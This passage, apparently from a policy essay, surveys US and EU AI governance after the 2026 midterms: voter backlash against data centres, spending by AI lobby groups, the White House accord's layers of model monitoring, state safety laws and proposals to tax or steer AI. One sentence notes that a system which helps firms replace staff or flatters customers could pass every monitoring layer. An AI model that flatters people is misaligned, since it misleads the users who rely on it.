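Unlike poll respondents, voters who choose a candidate for her views on AI may have to accept views they dislike on other subjects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the midterm elections of 3 November, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Many Democrats had campaigned against data centres. In an NBC exit poll described in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin), 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor.

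This doesn't mean that AI decided the election. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* mentions a poll in which Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after allowing for party, ideology and background. But people often adopt the views of politicians they already like, so supporting Democrats could also have led people to oppose data centres.

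Local ballots are better evidence because people voted on data centres alone. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that voters in ten states considered 41 measures and favoured new limits or requirements in 40. Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Conneaut and Defiance banned centres using more than 25 megawatts, while Granville and Hubbard banned all data centres.

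People who made their money in AI and technology spent heavily on the elections, on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. The group Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter rules. Anthropic provided half the money that Public First's political arm had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the two groups' results.

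| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54m | more than $63m |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected, by the first count | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because many of its candidates had safe seats. Its best-known victory came in June, when it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI safety law, in a congressional primary. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million to help him. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on the next governor, Byron Donalds, who then supported state regulations that its donors oppose. Elon Musk spent far more, about $224 million on Republicans in Texas alone, and they lost nearly every statewide race, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

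Money may have more effect after an election, because blocking a law is easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats will need at least four Republican votes to pass one. If the president vetoes a bill, they will need eleven Republican senators and about thirty House Republicans to override him.

### What Washington has done

President Trump has opposed slowing AI because he fears China would gain an advantage. Instead of new legislation, he and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it has four layers. Companies monitor their models for problems including hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. An internal team tests whether the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee makes sure the problems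 are fixed.

The accord is voluntary and doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. Companies that follow it may catch dangerous systems sooner, but an obedient system that helped a company replace its staff or flatter its customers could pass every layer. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows.

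The administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but adopted a weaker one after Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

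The case for overriding state AI laws is largely about growth. An industry association estimates that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all of it from the extra tax revenue that faster AI adoption would bring in. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers only government finances, so it can't show whether the state laws prevent harm worth more than $600 billion.

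Some AI companies have asked for help in slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Companies that would slow down only if their rivals did too can make such appeals sincerely and still keep racing. The appeals are evidence that not every supplier wants the fastest possible growth.

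By early December, Congress had not turned any of this into law. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As first written, it would have stopped states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would still apply. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

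### States, Europe and the data centres

Several states have acted without waiting for Congress. A California law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who warn about dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores championed, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. These laws mostly produce information. They could raise what Lo and Zhao call targeting accuracy, because buyers, journalists and insurers would know more about which systems had gone wrong. They do little about well-known harms that are still profitable.

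Other state laws regulate products directly. California requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be children to take a break at least every three hours. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in August 2025, though licensed therapists may still use it for office work. The evidence of benefit is stronger for therapy chatbots than for companions, so Illinois legislators may have misjudged what benefits people, as customers can, by banning some of the more useful products and leaving companions on sale.

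The European Union has postponed its most demanding AI rules. Its AI Act requires testing, documentation and human oversight for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and school admissions. Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July moved them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The amending law also bans AI-generated child abuse material and intimate images. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but until the duties begin, suppliers that test their systems must compete with rivals that have not.

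Limits on data centres affect how much computing a place can host, regardless of what the computing is for. A town's ban on centres above 25 megawatts applies equally to one used for medical research and one used to generate advertisements. Voters mostly weren't trying to choose between AI systems. When the researchers asked people in August to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their bills, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry.

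The limits could slow growth if enough places adopted them. Texas matters most because it accounts for about a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due to open by 2030, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium. If other states adopt limits, developers may simply build in a neighbouring state. Owners of existing centres could profit from the bans, since they would face fewer new competitors and could charge higher rents.

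| Decision | What it changes | Which AI it favours |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary checks for dangerous behaviour | Neither, beyond possibly catching unsafe systems |
| Federal action against state laws | Fewer restrictions | Growth-maximising |
| EU delay | Later duties for high-risk uses | Growth-maximising, for a year or more |
| California and New York safety laws | More public information | Human-benefiting, weakly |
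| California's rules for companion chatbots | The design of the product | Human-benefiting, if the reminders work |
| Illinois's therapy ban | Which products companies may sell | Neither clearly, despite its aim |
| Local limits on data centres | The amount and location of computing | Neither |

Very little on this list changes what a company earns by building one kind of AI instead of another, though economists have proposed several ways to do that.

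### Steering innovation

In *Steering Technological Progress* (2020), Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz ask when a government should tax or subsidise an innovation because of its effect on workers. A firm that adopts a new machine takes wages as given and ignores what happens to them when many firms do the same. If owners are richer than workers, a dollar moved from wages to profits reduces welfare even though output stays the same. A simplified version of their argument is:

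social value = ΔY + θ × ΔW

ΔY is the extra output, ΔW is the change in total wages, and θ measures how much more an extra dollar is worth to a worker than to an owner. The term θ × ΔW is also the right subsidy, or the right tax if it is negative. Suppose a dollar is worth twice as much to a worker, so that θ is 1, and a developer can build only one of two systems:

| | System that replaces workers | System that assists workers |
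|---|---|---|
| Extra output | $100m | $70m |
| Change in wages | −$80m | +$40m |
| Change in owners' income | +$180m | +$30m |
| Social value | $20m | $110m |

A competitive market would choose the replacing system because it produces more. An $80 million tax on that system and a $40 million subsidy for the other would reverse the choice.

The main objection is that it may be cheaper to let output grow and share it afterwards. In this example, a government could accept the replacing system and take $150 million from its owners, leaving them the $30 million they would have had from the assisting one. Workers would need $120 million to be as well off as under the assisting system. So redistribution is better if administration and lost investment waste less than a fifth of the money. Korinek and Stiglitz accept the principle and find that steering is worth more when redistribution works badly.

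But the objection holds only if the government actually collects the money. Workers who accept a system that replaces them give up their bargaining power in return for a promise of later payment. With steered technology, they are paid through wages from the start, without depending on a yearly vote. That advantage disappears as labour loses its value. In Korinek and Stiglitz's analysis, the gains from steering rise at first and then decline, and governments should rely more on redistribution. Governments could still steer innovation towards things that improve life outside work, such as better medicine.

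### AI that makes workers more valuable

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson think AI could raise demand for human skill if developers aimed for that. A tool might help a nurse handle cases that now need a doctor, or help an electrician diagnose an unfamiliar fault. *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023) proposes public funding for research on such tools and a team of government experts who could advise on which ones schools and hospitals should buy. Governments pay for much of health care and education, so they could select these systems as customers, without regulating anyone else.

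They also want to stop taxing workers more heavily than machines. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the American system taxed labour at roughly 25% or more, but equipment and software at about 5%. If those rates are simply added to cost, a worker paid $50,000 costs a firm $62,500, while a machine priced at $55,000 costs it $57,750. The firm buys the machine, even though the worker would be cheaper without the taxes.

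Regulators may be unable to predict which tools will help workers. The AI system that let an insurance employee handle a quarter more claims seemed to assist her. But if the number of claims stays the same, four employees can now do the work of five, and the insurer may dismiss one. If lower prices bring in many more customers, it may hire instead. Whether the system replaces or assists people therefore depends on demand, which nobody knows when the software goes on sale. Equal taxation largely avoids this problem, since officials don't have to decide which tools are good. But it can't save jobs once machines do everything for less even when taxed equally.

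### What to tax when wages shrink

Personal income tax and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. In the first of two stages that Korinek and Lockwood describe, machines replace workers but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Governments could then rely mainly on taxing consumption. A consumption tax reaches people who live off their wealth, and it doesn't discourage investment the way a tax on capital does.

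In the second stage, AI systems use a growing share of output themselves. A tax on human consumption would not cover that share, so the government would have to tax the AI systems or their capital.

A consumption tax could also make P5 harder to satisfy well before then. In the earlier example, an owner spent 1% of her wealth on people each year, while a fund reinvested everything. With a 25% consumption tax, she would pay $1.25 billion for every $1 billion of goods and services she gave people, and the fund would pay no consumption tax. The tax would therefore penalise the spending that Grilo's claim depends on. A rebate for spending on basic needs would help, as would adding a modest tax on capital.

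The usual objection to taxing capital is that it moves abroad. A finished data centre can't leave, but its owner can build the next one in a country with lower taxes. Governments can try to prevent this. Days after the midterms, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas, though he wanted to keep the construction at home, not to tax it. Governments could also tax AI companies according to where their customers live, because people move less readily than money. That works as long as the final customers are people, since two AI systems trading with each other could put the sale wherever the tax was lowest.

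### Sharing the ownership

A government could also give people part ownership of the machines. In "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021), Altman proposed that large American companies give a national fund shares worth 2.5% of their value each year, and that the fund pay every adult. If the fund kept all its shares, it would own half of those companies after about 27 years. Altman also proposed a yearly tax on private land, which would help with the problem Korinek described, where machines and people compete for land.

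The United States has adopted a very small version of shared ownership. A 2025 law puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 7% a year after inflation, that would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, which is less than a month's wages for most workers.

Shared ownership would support P4 by giving people purchasing power, but it wouldn't by itself change which AI systems spread. A fund that wanted the highest return would invest in growth-maximising AI like any other investor. A government that relied on its dividends would also lose money whenever it restrained a profitable company, so it might regulate less strictly.

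Spreading the shares evenly would reduce this conflict for voters. Suppose a law would cut the profits of AI companies by $1 billion a year. If the roughly 260 million American adults owned the companies equally, each would lose about $4 a year, and most would support the law if it benefited them by more than that. Under today's ownership, the richest 1% of households would bear most of the loss while receiving about 1% of the benefit.
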